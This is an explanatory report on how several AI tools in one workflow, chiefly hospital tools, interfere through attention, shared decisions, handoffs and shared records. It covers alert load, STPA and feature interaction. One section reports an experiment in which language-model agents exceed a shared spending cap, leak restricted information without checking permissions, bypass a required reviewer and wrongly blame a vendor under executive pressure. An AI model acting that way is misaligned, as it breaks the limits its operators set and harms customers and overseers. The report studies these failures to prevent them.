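# Interactions between multiple AI tools in one workflow

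## Why tools that pass their own tests can fail together

Hospitals, trading firms and offices now run many AI tools side by side. These tools are deployed systems that predict, flag, recommend, write or act. They include risk models, image readers, trading algorithms and agents, which use a language model to plan and take several steps by themselves. Organisations mostly test and approve the tools one at a time, but the tools then share patients, queues and records, so one can change the effect of another. This change, called an interaction, can help or harm, and testing either tool alone will not reveal it.

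### One patient, five tools

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman, arrives at an emergency department with a fever, pain in her side and some confusion. Her care involves five tools. A sepsis alert uses her vital signs and blood results to flag likely sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A kidney-injury model estimates her risk of losing kidney function over the next two days. An image triage tool screens her CT scan and moves it up the radiologist's queue if it detects something suspicious. A note-writing tool, often called an AI scribe, records her conversation with the doctor and drafts the note. A drug-interaction checker compares each new prescription with the medicines listed in her record. The workflow is the sequence of people, tools and records involved in her care.

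A single workflow can involve more than five AI tools. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of several real nurses, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift.

Within twenty minutes, the sepsis alert, the kidney-injury model and the image triage tool each send a message to the same doctor's phone. When the doctor opens the prescribing screen, the checker adds two minor warnings. This build-up of alerts from several tools on one person or case is called alert stacking.

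The sepsis alert comes with a suggested treatment that includes gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The kidney-injury model comes with advice to avoid such drugs. These recommendations conflict, so the doctor cannot follow both.

So the doctor prescribes ciprofloxacin instead. The patient also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and ciprofloxacin can strengthen its effect enough to cause bleeding. The patient's daughter mentioned the warfarin, but the note-writing tool left it out of the draft, and the doctor signed the draft in a hurry. This hospital fills its medicine list from signed notes, so the checker finds no warfarin on the list and gives no warning. An error like this, which a later tool accepts as valid input and builds on, is called a cascading error.

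The checker worked as its designers intended. The sepsis treatment and the kidney advice were each defensible. The note-writing tool made a mistake, but its error rate may have been no higher than its testers had accepted, because they expected a doctor to read each draft.

### What a tool's own test establishes

Suppose the hospital tried the sepsis alert on 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom had sepsis, with these (invented) results:

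| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%), and this is the measure that a doctor on the ward mostly experiences.

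That figure depends on how common sepsis is among the patients, and another tool can change how common it is. Say the hospital installs a second model in the emergency department, which catches most sepsis early, so that staff send those patients straight to intensive care. Only 10 of the next 1,000 patients on the ward have sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the original alert now flags 8 of them, along with 99 patients who don't have it. Its positive predictive value has dropped from 30% to about 7%, and nobody has touched it. (In practice the sensitivity would probably move too, since the cases that slip past the first model are likely to be the harder ones.)

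Independent validation means testing a tool without the other tools it will work beside. It measures how often the tool's outputs are correct on a particular set of cases and inputs. A tool that fails this test should not be used on a ward. But expecting a tool that passes to be as accurate in daily use means assuming that the people, inputs and surroundings will stay as they were in the test.

*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, points out that a tool's accuracy on past data does not necessarily show how it will influence care. In the report's example, a sepsis alert's effectiveness may depend on whether it runs in an emergency department or on a ward, how staff fit it into their work, and what activities compete with it. Those activities include every other alert on the doctor's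 phone. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices by 2025, but clearance does not necessarily require evidence of better outcomes for patients.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, states that a system's performance cannot be inferred from the performance of its components. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) is more useful to testers with a limited budget because it gives two conditions under which the inference holds. First, a component's tested behaviour must remain a reliable guide to its behaviour once installed, with any departures bounded and traceable to the installation. Second, the behaviour of the whole system must follow from the behaviour of the components and their specified interactions. When both conditions hold, testers can accept the component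 results and concentrate on testing the connections.

The hospital meets neither condition. The sepsis alert's positive predictive value shifted when another tool was added, and nobody specified that the note-writing tool would supply the checker's input. There are still few direct measurements of the resulting loss. Axios (2026) reported that most health AI tools are tested only in isolation, and cited an analysis by the Korean AI scientist Kwansub Yun which suggests that they become less reliable when used together.

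### Four routes from one tool to another

Tools affect each other through a person's attention, a shared decision, a passed-on output or a shared environment.

Competition for a doctor's attention is the easiest interaction to overlook, because no data moves between the tools and a diagram of the hospital's software would show no link. The scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* reports that clinicians often override frequent alerts of low relevance. A doctor who has dismissed poor alerts from four tools in an hour may well dismiss a good one from a fifth. The fifth tool's measured sensitivity would be unchanged, but clinicians would act on a smaller share of true cases.

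Two tools are linked whenever their outputs affect the same decision, as with the antibiotic. Doctors notice when the tools openly conflict, but agreement can mislead them without their noticing. If the sepsis alert and the kidney-injury model both react to the same faulty blood result, the doctor gets two warnings based on a single piece of evidence.

At a handoff, one tool's output becomes another's input. Clinical notes can go through many handoffs. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University says model outputs are used in insurance claims, checks of a patient's medicines and future visits, among other things. Many notes also contain failures that could be passed on. *One note in three* (2026), a census of three deployed AI scribes, found at least one verified failure in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%), and its method probably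 missed some. This figure doesn't show how many of the failures a later tool would pick up and build on, and some failures, such as a missing blood thinner, matter far more than others, such as a misspelt street name.

The shared environment is whatever the tools both act on and draw from, such as records, beds, a queue or a market. When a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics, the treatment changes the blood results that a kidney-injury model uses. It also changes the records later used to retrain both tools, an effect that Akhil Vaid and colleagues have studied in simulations. In a market, each algorithm's sale moves the price that the others respond to, as happened rapidly in the Flash Crash of May 2010.

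One incident can have several causes. The missed warfarin passed through a handoff, but it reached that handoff because the doctor, busy with other alerts, signed without reading.

### Where the idea comes from

Telephone engineers met the problem decades ago. Once computers controlled the switches, companies could sell features such as call waiting and call forwarding as additions to the basic service, and they wanted several suppliers to write them at the same time. Bowen, Dworack and colleagues (1989), in *The feature interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, identified a key obstacle to this, feature interaction, which gave the problem its name. Keck and Kuehn (1998), in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, describe it as a combination of services behaving differently from what one would expect from each service alone.

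Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) observe in *Feature interaction* that developers usually build and test features in isolation. In one of their examples, a telephone customer has both call waiting and forwarding-when-busy, and a second call comes in while she is talking. If the system forwards the call, call waiting has failed, and if it holds the call, forwarding has failed. In another example, Ann has blocked her own phone from calling Carl, and Ben forwards his calls to Carl. When Ann calls Ben, both features work, but her call still reaches Carl.

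Some of the formal methods they review make the definition exact. Let B be the basic service, F₁ and F₂ two features, and P₁ and P₂ the properties that the features should guarantee. B with F₁ satisfies P₁, and B with F₂ satisfies P₂, but B with both features does not satisfy both P₁ and P₂. Each supplier's test was correct, but no supplier tested the two features together.

Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. Five tools form 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more; twenty tools form 190 pairs and over a million combinations. Calder and colleagues conclude that manual inspection and simple testing are inadequate in general, and report that many researchers first filter out the unlikely combinations, then examine the rest closely.

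Some interactions are intended and should be kept, though Zave (1999) complains in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that most of the literature treats every interaction as a fault to remove. For example, when two phone features both apply to a busy line, a designer may deliberately use a priority setting so that one suppresses the other. A hospital does the same when it sets up its drug warnings so that a severe one suppresses a trivial one.

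The telephone work is only a partial guide, though. Engineers can check a phone feature's specification by logic, but a sepsis model has an error rate, and tired people carry out much of the workflow around it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied people and machinery together. In 1979 he wrote a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He published the argument in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and extended it to other industries in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators would have handled any one of them easily, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made things worse by following their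 training, and more than half the core melted.

Perrow's explanation rests on two properties of a system. Complexity, in his sense, means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways, through shared connections, feedback loops and indirect information. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, because steps follow in a fixed order and cannot wait. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Systems with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that starts from small failures, without anyone having done anything seriously wrong, which is what Perrow means by a "normal" accident. Many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on Perrow's book by a US patient-safety service.

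In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow recommends building a system from modules so that a failure in one does not spread. He notes that engineers can then test each module independently instead of testing the whole. A person who approves AI tools one by one is treating them as modules of this sort. Whether they are depends on how the tools are connected and how much time staff have to stop and check. Adding an alert may not help either. Perrow argued that warnings and safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident.

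High Reliability Theory, a rival to Perrow's theory, relies on training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level to prevent accidents. The encyclopedia entry, which favours Perrow's theory, reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents in the US nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate. The entry also acknowledges that ordinary component failures are far more common than system accidents, and it attributes Chernobyl and Bhopal to mismanagement rather than to system accidents. Someone tracing a failed workflow should therefore look for one broken tool before suspecting the combination of tools.

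Machine learning adds to the problem because a model adjusts to the data it receives, including any faults. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes what Google's engineers had learned from running such systems. It argues from experience and reports no experiment. Its best-known principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", concerns a model's inputs and settings. Suppose the kidney-injury model takes the sepsis score as an input, and the score has always run too high, so the model learned in training to discount it. The supplier then corrects the score without telling anyone. The kidney-injury model still discounts it, so the correction makes the model's estimates too low.

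Sculley and colleagues similarly argue that improving one model can make a group of models perform worse. For example, two image readers might each miss 10 tumours in 100 for unrelated reasons, so that only about 1 tumour is missed by both. If the hospital replaces one with a better reader that misses only 6, but the other reader also misses those 6, the number missed by both rises from about 1 to 6.

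They also warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, as the checker used the scribe's notes. The systems can belong to different organisations. For example, stock-market models at two investment companies can influence each other through the trades they trigger.

### Three unlike bodies of evidence

Most of the evidence on how tools interact comes from markets, clinical alerts and experiments on agents, and "AI" means something different in each.

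Trading algorithms are often simple rules. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Such a loss doesn't require a wrong prediction. Trading incidents show that interactions between fast automated systems can lose real money, but they are a poor guide to a hospital ward, where a doctor or nurse usually stands between one tool's output and the next event.

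Clinical alerts often involve no machine learning either. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) notes that decision-support software has historically tended to mean rule-based reminders and drug-interaction flags. Wells and Park leave fixed-point scores out of their inventory of nursing AI, and Angus and colleagues cover only newer techniques. Those limits are reasonable for research on learned models, but a hospital that adopted them would overlook its drug-interaction checker, which interrupts the doctor as much as any neural network does. Studies of the older alerts are therefore still good evidence about attention, but much weaker evidence about how a learned model fails when its inputs shift.

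Evidence on agents passing work to one another comes mostly from experiments. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) tested six medical multi-agent systems on existing datasets and audited 14,400 cases, step by step, for failures in the collaboration. No hospital could inspect its own staff this closely, and an experimenter can rerun the same case with one agent changed. But the experiment doesn't reproduce working conditions in a hospital, where a clinician may be signing a draft note while several alerts wait on their phone.

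## Listing the tools and the ways each pair can interfere

Anyone approving or auditing a workflow first needs to know which tools are in it. They can find out by following one patient or case from start to finish and listing every tool involved. This works better than checking purchasing records, which omit tools that arrived in a software update and rules that staff wrote themselves.

### The inventory

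For the hospital with five tools, the list might look like this (the details are invented):

| Tool | Inputs | Outputs | Model and version | Owner | Users | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Vital signs, blood results | Phone alert, suggested order | Risk model, 3.2 | Emergency department | Doctors, nurses | Alert, fill in an order for signature |
| Kidney-injury model | Blood results, age, medicine list | Phone alert, advice on drugs | Risk model, 1.8 | Kidney team | Doctors | Alert |
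| Image triage tool | CT scans | Queue position, phone alert | Image network, 5.0 | Radiology | Radiologists, doctors | Reorder the queue, alert |
| Note-writing tool | Recorded conversation | Draft note | Language model, version chosen by supplier | Medical records | Doctors | Draft |
| Drug-interaction checker | New prescriptions, medicine list | Warning on the prescribing screen | Fixed rules, March update | Pharmacy | Doctors, pharmacists | Warn, block severe combinations |

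The medicine list appears twice as an input and never as an output. At this hospital, it comes from the signed notes, which the note-writing tool drafts. The inventory should trace every shared record to its source in this way, because tools often interact through a record that nobody thinks of as a connection. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted companies that use agents and found that few had deliberately linked their agents. Agents working for different employees could still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

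The model column shows which tools are likely to make the same mistakes, a problem covered in "Judging how much agreement between tools is worth". The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health service, shows why the version and owner columns are needed. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the rules behind the VA's clinical alerts and recommendations. Nobody was responsible for checking whether a rule was still clinically useful after it went live. Staff recorded the reason for each rule during approval, but nothing linked that reason to the rule afterwards, so an inventory also needs a column for each tool's purpose.

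*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the VA had about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. About a third of the rules came from the supplier of the record system, and some of these were several versions out of date. Renaming an order locally could break a supplier's rule without anyone noticing. One staff member told the researchers that "if nobody submits a ticket, we just don't know that." These rules were mostly hand-written, but a learned model that reads the same order names can break in the same way.

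### Choosing which pairs to study

A workflow with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Few hospitals can properly study all 190 pairs among twenty tools, and in most pairs the tools would not affect each other.

A quicker way is to start from what the tools share. For each person, decision, record and scarce resource, such as a scanner or a bed, list the tools that use or affect it. Only tools on the same list need examining as a pair. Suppose six of the twenty tools send alerts to the ward doctors, five read or write the medicine list, and four influence when a patient goes home. Those lists contain 15, 10 and 6 pairs, so at most 31 pairs need examining.

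The remaining pairs can be ranked by how badly they could hurt a patient, whether staff could undo the harm, and whether anyone would notice in time. Silent failures, such as a warning that never appears, should go near the top because they are harder for a doctor to notice than two contradictory messages on a phone.

| Pair | What links them | What could go wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, kidney-injury model | Same blood results, same treatment | Advice conflicts, or one faulty result triggers both | Study |
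| Sepsis alert, image triage tool | Same doctor's phone | One alert buries the other | Count with all alerts |
| Sepsis alert, note-writing tool | Same doctor | An alert interrupts the reading of a draft | Count with all alerts |
| Sepsis alert, drug checker | Suggested order goes to the checker | The checker misses a clash within the order | Study |
| Kidney-injury model, image triage tool | The CT scan | A kidney warning leads staff to scan without contrast dye, producing images unlike those in the triage tool's test | Check once |
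| Kidney-injury model, note-writing tool | Medicine list | A missing drug makes the risk estimate too low | Study |
| Kidney-injury model, drug checker | Same prescription | The doctor avoids one drug and picks another that is also unsafe | Study |
| Image triage tool, note-writing tool | Same doctor | An alert interrupts the reading of a draft | Count with all alerts |
| Image triage tool, drug checker | Same doctor | The doctor dismisses a warning to answer an alert | Count with all alerts |
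| Note-writing tool, drug checker | Medicine list | A missing drug means no warning | Study |

Five pairs are worth a full study. The four that share only a doctor's attention don't need separate studies, because the relevant measure is the total number of interruptions from all five tools.

This sorting only works for links that somebody has listed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When people took the cars on ferries, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive off until tow trucks arrived. A list of the car's parts would not have included the ferry. It helps to have the people who do the work read the table of pairs, because they know about conditions that such a list leaves out.

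### Limits that no pair breaks

Even a perfect table of pairs can miss a failure that involves more than two tools. Suppose a company allows each customer at most $40 in compensation per quarter, and five service agents may each grant $10 without approval. Any two agents can grant only $20 between them, so a check of every pair finds nothing wrong. Any four can grant $40, which is still within the cap, but all five together can grant $50 and exceed it.

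The $10 allowance is invented, but the five agents and the $40 cap come from an experiment in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla et al., 2026). Tools in a hospital can also exceed a shared limit. One may recommend fluids for sepsis, another a drug diluted in a large bag of fluid, and a third more fluid before a scan. Each amount is within its own guideline, but a patient with a weak heart may not cope with the total.

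The inventory therefore also needs a list of shared limits. Each entry should give the maximum, every tool that draws on it, and where someone keeps a running total. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) suggests that the entry for any shared rule also state what counts as a violation and which records an observer would need to prove one. Specifying the records is easy to neglect, but tools can break a limit without leaving any record of it.

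Ma and colleagues define an interaction risk as the possibility that an interaction contributes to a material violation of some organisational property, such as the cap. They write each risk as *r* = (*o*, *φ*), where *o* is the operation (granting compensation) and *φ* is the property it must preserve (the cap). Let *τ* be the record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and changes to records, and let *K* be the policies, permissions and facts that applied. Then *φ*(*τ*, *K*) is 1 if the property holds at the relevant point and 0 otherwise.

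A zero doesn't prove that an interaction was to blame, since one agent could have overpaid alone. The definition therefore requires an investigator to identify the boundary where the agents' work meets, show how it contributed, show that the property no longer held, and cite the recorded steps that connect these findings.

The researchers listed thirteen such risks and built small simulated company workflows for five of them, one per risk. They ran the workflows 1,158 times with ten language models from seven vendors, including 138 runs in supplementary tests.

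| Simulated workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents compensate one customer | Total exceeds the shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| A reviewer investigates an incident that a powerful vice-president blames on a vendor | The report wrongly blames the vendor | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| A discount request passes through summaries and records | The customer's email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted | 38 of 150 (25%) |
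| One agent asks a specialist agent for information on someone's behalf | Restricted information reaches an unauthorised person | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| An agent chooses who reviews a contract | The work bypasses the reviewer with the necessary policy evidence | 149 of 240 (62%) |

When an intern made the same claim about the vendor, the false blame appeared in only 1.7% of reports. Under stronger pressure to perform, the service agents made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. In the workflow with restricted information, the specialist agent had a channel for asking what the requester was allowed to see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs.

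Changing the model is unlikely to be enough to prevent these failures. Four of the five occurred with all ten models, and the fifth occurred with six. No model was safest in every workflow. However, later steps stopped many errors. In the discount workflow, they caught 60 of 96 cases of wrong information before it reached the customer.

The experiment shows that agents can each stay within their own limits and still break a shared one, repeatedly and with many different models. The percentages don't predict how often a real company would see such failures, because the researchers designed the workflows so that each failure could happen, and the compensation workflow included a customer who was trying to take advantage.

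Ma and colleagues also tested a way to find and repair the failures with three further agents. An auditor agent receives the record of a run, without labels that would give away the answer, and maps which agents, tools and documents affected each other. It reports where the property first failed, how the failure spread, which steps are the evidence and what must change. A repair agent then changes the workflow's controls, but not the models or the task. A reviewer agent compares the old and new versions and can send the repair back. The researchers then rerun the repaired workflow and audit the new record.

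The auditor agent checked 100 runs and found the planted failure in all 44 that contained one. It also made 81 separate findings, and for 80 of them every cited step could be located in the record. When the same model was given only a simple request for an audit, this was true of only 42 of its 87 findings. The choice of model still mattered, since one other model with the full instructions caught only 18 of the 44 failures.

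After the repairs, the targeted failures occurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. The compensation agents stayed under the cap in all 20 of their runs. But each repair was retested with a single model, and the 44 failures in the earlier audit came from a deliberately mixed sample, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The new audits also produced 30 findings about other problems, so a hospital that repairs one joint limit will probably find more to fix.

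### STPA on one pair of tools

The auditor agent needs a record of past events. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can find a dangerous interaction before the tools are switched on. It treats safety as a matter of control, meaning who or what can act, on what information, and with what effect.

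One pair is the sepsis alert and the drug-interaction checker. The alert fills in an order for two antibiotics, gentamicin and vancomycin, and the doctor signs for both with one click. Each drug can harm the kidneys, and the risk is greater when a patient gets both.

The analysis begins with the loss to prevent, which here is lasting kidney damage. The next step is to identify a hazard, a condition that could lead to this loss. Here, the hazard is that a patient receives two drugs that are dangerous together and nobody has weighed the risk. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is that the doctor must see a warning before the patient receives both drugs.

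The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The alert proposes an order, the doctor signs it, and the checker can warn the doctor or block the order. Blood results and the medicine list provide feedback. The diagram also includes the pharmacy team and the supplier, who can change the checker's rules. MIT's *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology* (2025) adds that interactions must be defined between parts at the same level as well as between levels, so the diagram needs a line from the alert to the checker.

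After that, the analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas and colleagues list four ways, which apply to the checker as follows:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The checker does not warn when the doctor orders both antibiotics together |
| Provided | The checker blocks an antibiotic when the patient needs it at once and has no good alternative |
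| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The checker warns after a nurse has given the first doses |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The checker keeps blocking the order after a pharmacist has approved it |

Each entry lists the source, the type of error, the action and the context. The context matters most, because whether a warning is safe depends on when it appears.

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. The missing warning could be caused by the checker's own logic. In their analysis of the VA's system, Thomas and colleagues describe a scenario in which the software compares each new medicine with those the patient already takes, but not with other new medicines in the same order, so it gives no warning even though it has all the information it needs. The cause could also lie in the feedback, if the hospital has renamed one of the drugs and the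 checker's rule no longer recognises it. Or the checker may issue the warning, but another sepsis alert covers it on the screen. Even if the doctor sees the warning and cancels one drug, a nurse may give a dose that is already prepared.

The first cause is a true interaction. A test of the checker alone might enter one prescription at a time, and the checker would pass. But the sepsis alert makes it routine to order both drugs at once, and the checker does not compare drugs within the same order. The analysis also suggests a fix, which is to require the checker to compare everything in an order. Sending the alert's suggested order through the checker would test that fix.

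With older methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, analysts list the components and work out how each one could fail, how likely that is and what would follow. This works well for a pump or a valve, but the checker in this example did what its designers had specified, so it had not failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case, the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal for them. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, as it should after a landing, while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

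They argue that analyzing parts separately is reliable only if the parts work independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on each other, and interact in ways that can be studied pair by pair and then combined. The five hospital tools don't meet the first three conditions, and because of the compensation cap, they don't meet the last one either.

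STPA doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, so someone still has to decide which ones to fix first. Its results also depend on how well the analysts know the workflow. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but they developed and teach the method. Aviation authorities from several countries examined it with Thomas and identified both benefits and limitations, according to MIT's summary of their 2024 evaluation. It makes sense for a hospital to use STPA on the few pairs that the table marks for study and keep ordinary failure lists for the hardware.

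Without a list of how the tools can interfere with each other, teams often wait for complaints. In a 2016 survey of chief medical information officers cited by Thomas and colleagues, 83% had learned of malfunctions in decision-support software from users' reports, and only 31% from system testing.

### When another organisation owns a tool

A hospital can act on what it finds only if it has authority over the tools involved. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute prepared a framework for the Australian government, published under its AI Safety Institute in August 2026. The framework sorts systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

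| Tier | Hospital example | Main risk factors | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | A note-writing agent passes work to the hospital's billing agent | Free-text handoffs, agents built on the same model, no check against the overall task, agents working faster than people can review | The hospital |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | The billing agent negotiates with an insurer's agent under a contract | Different meanings for the same word, divergent interests, no view into the other side's systems, actions that one side cannot reverse | The hospital for its own agent; the parties or a platform for the shared rules |
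| Open environments: no central authority | A patient's personal agent contacts the hospital's booking agent | Counterparties that nobody can verify, collective behaviour that nobody governs | The hospital for its own agent; otherwise only voluntary collective action |

In the singular tier, the hospital owns both agents, so it can stop them, read both sets of logs and test them together. If the insurer owns one of them, the hospital can't inspect that agent's design or settings, and its own log doesn't cover what that agent does. It can test the real combination only if the insurer agrees to take part. It also can't take back data it has already sent to the insurer.

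In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, and the agent begins several days of negotiation with a seller's agent. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the same company, staff could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A second check immediately before the commitment would have prevented the purchase. A cooling-off period would have let the buyer withdraw, but only if the shared rules already included one.

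A workflow can also change tiers without the hospital changing anything. For example, a booking agent designed for human callers moves into a different tier when patients start using their own agents. The inventory should therefore record who or what may be at the other end of each connection.

The framework covers only agents based on language models, and its tiers fit bought-in software less well. Reid and colleagues place an agent that a vendor runs for an organisation in the singular tier, since the organisation still has authority over the system. The VA had such authority over its alert rules, yet its staff could not directly modify the supplier's rules, and later updates often broke their workarounds. For every external tool, the owner column should therefore name both the supplier and the responsible person in the hospital. It should also state whether the hospital can refuse an update,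 obtain the logs and switch the tool off without the supplier's help.

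## Estimating the combined alert load

Before launch, the hospital can use figures it already has to estimate how many alerts its five tools will send together.

### The calculation

Suppose five tools each look for a different condition with a specificity of 95%. A patient with none of the conditions has a 95% chance of getting no false alert from a given tool. If the tools err independently, the chance of getting none from all five is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so 22.6% of these patients get at least one false alert. For *n* such tools with different specificities, the share who get at least one is 1 − *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₙ.

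People often add the error rates instead. Diagnostic Imaging's *Too much of a good thing* (2020), an opinion article about radiology, warns that ten algorithms with false-positive rates of 5% add up to 50%. If the ten are independent, the share of patients with a false alert is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding the rates gives the average number of false alerts, 50 per 100 patients, which is higher because some patients get two or more.

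The person who answers the phone cares more about the number of alerts. Among *N* patients, a tool sends *N* × prevalence × sensitivity true alerts and *N* × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) false ones. With 1,000 patients, a prevalence of 1% for each condition and a sensitivity of 90%, the totals are:

| | One tool | Five tools |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 45 |
| False alerts | 49.5 | 247.5 |
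| All alerts | 58.5 | 292.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 15% |

A committee that approves the tools one at a time sees the same 15% figure five times. If a doctor needs two minutes to check an alert, one tool adds about two hours of work per 1,000 patients, and five tools add almost ten hours.

### Overlapping and repeated alerts

Real tools are rarely independent, since one faulty blood result can set off several of them. Overlap doesn't change the total number of alerts, which is still about 58 per tool, but it changes how many patients have them. Among patients without the conditions, 5% get false alerts if all five tools flag the same patients, and 25% do if no two tools flag the same patient. The figure for independent tools, 22.6%, is close to that upper limit, so a hospital that assumes independence will not understate the share by much.

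Overlap matters more once the hospital combines all the alerts on a patient into one message. With independent tools, about 260 of the 1,000 patients would have a message, and 44 of them (17%) would have one containing a correct alert. If the false alerts all fell on the same patients, only about 92 would have a message, and the same 44 (48%) would have one containing a correct alert.

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three tools for detecting bleeding in the brain on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. On the 3,726 scans without a bleed, the tools raised 105, 94 and 39 false alarms. Independent tools with these error rates would have flagged about 233 different scans. The actual number was at most 209, even counting scans that only a radiologist had misread, so the false alarms overlapped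 somewhat more than chance would predict. Still, the tools tended to be wrong about different things. The first tool placed 85 of its 110 false marks on the membrane between the halves of the brain or on the large veins nearby, while the second placed only 7 of its 98 there.

The calculation so far assumes that each tool scores each patient once. But the Epic Sepsis Model, which is used in hundreds of US hospitals, produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays. Its positive predictive value was 14.5% when counted once per patient but only 4% when counted once per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital should therefore ask whether a supplier's figure is per patient or per prediction, and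 use the per-prediction figure unless it plans to silence repeat alerts.

Running the tools on past admissions gives a better estimate. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, tested a model this way using admissions to a children's intensive care unit with about 100 beds. They scored each patient every 1, 2 or 12 hours, blocked repeat alerts for 0, 12 or 24 hours, and counted alerts per patient per day. When set to warn before 80% of emergencies such as cardiac arrests, the model produced 0.20 alerts per patient per day, or about 20 a day if the unit is full. They ran the model and the unit's older warning tool separately. A hospital could run all five of its tools on the same admissions and count the overlapping alerts directly.

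The replay should also report the number of alerts in the busiest hour, which a daily average doesn't show. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied the second Epic model at four US health systems and found that alerts were most frequent immediately after admission (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The image triage tool and the drug checker are likely to produce many alerts then too.

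Past admissions are a poor guide to alert load when the patient population changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts from the first Epic model rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

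### How staff respond as alerts accumulate

Most of what researchers know about alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after receiving too many, or too many useless ones, comes from systems older than today's AI tools.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients' monitors produced over 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

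These figures cover what the staff heard but not how they reacted. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at another hospital, where a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the alarms.

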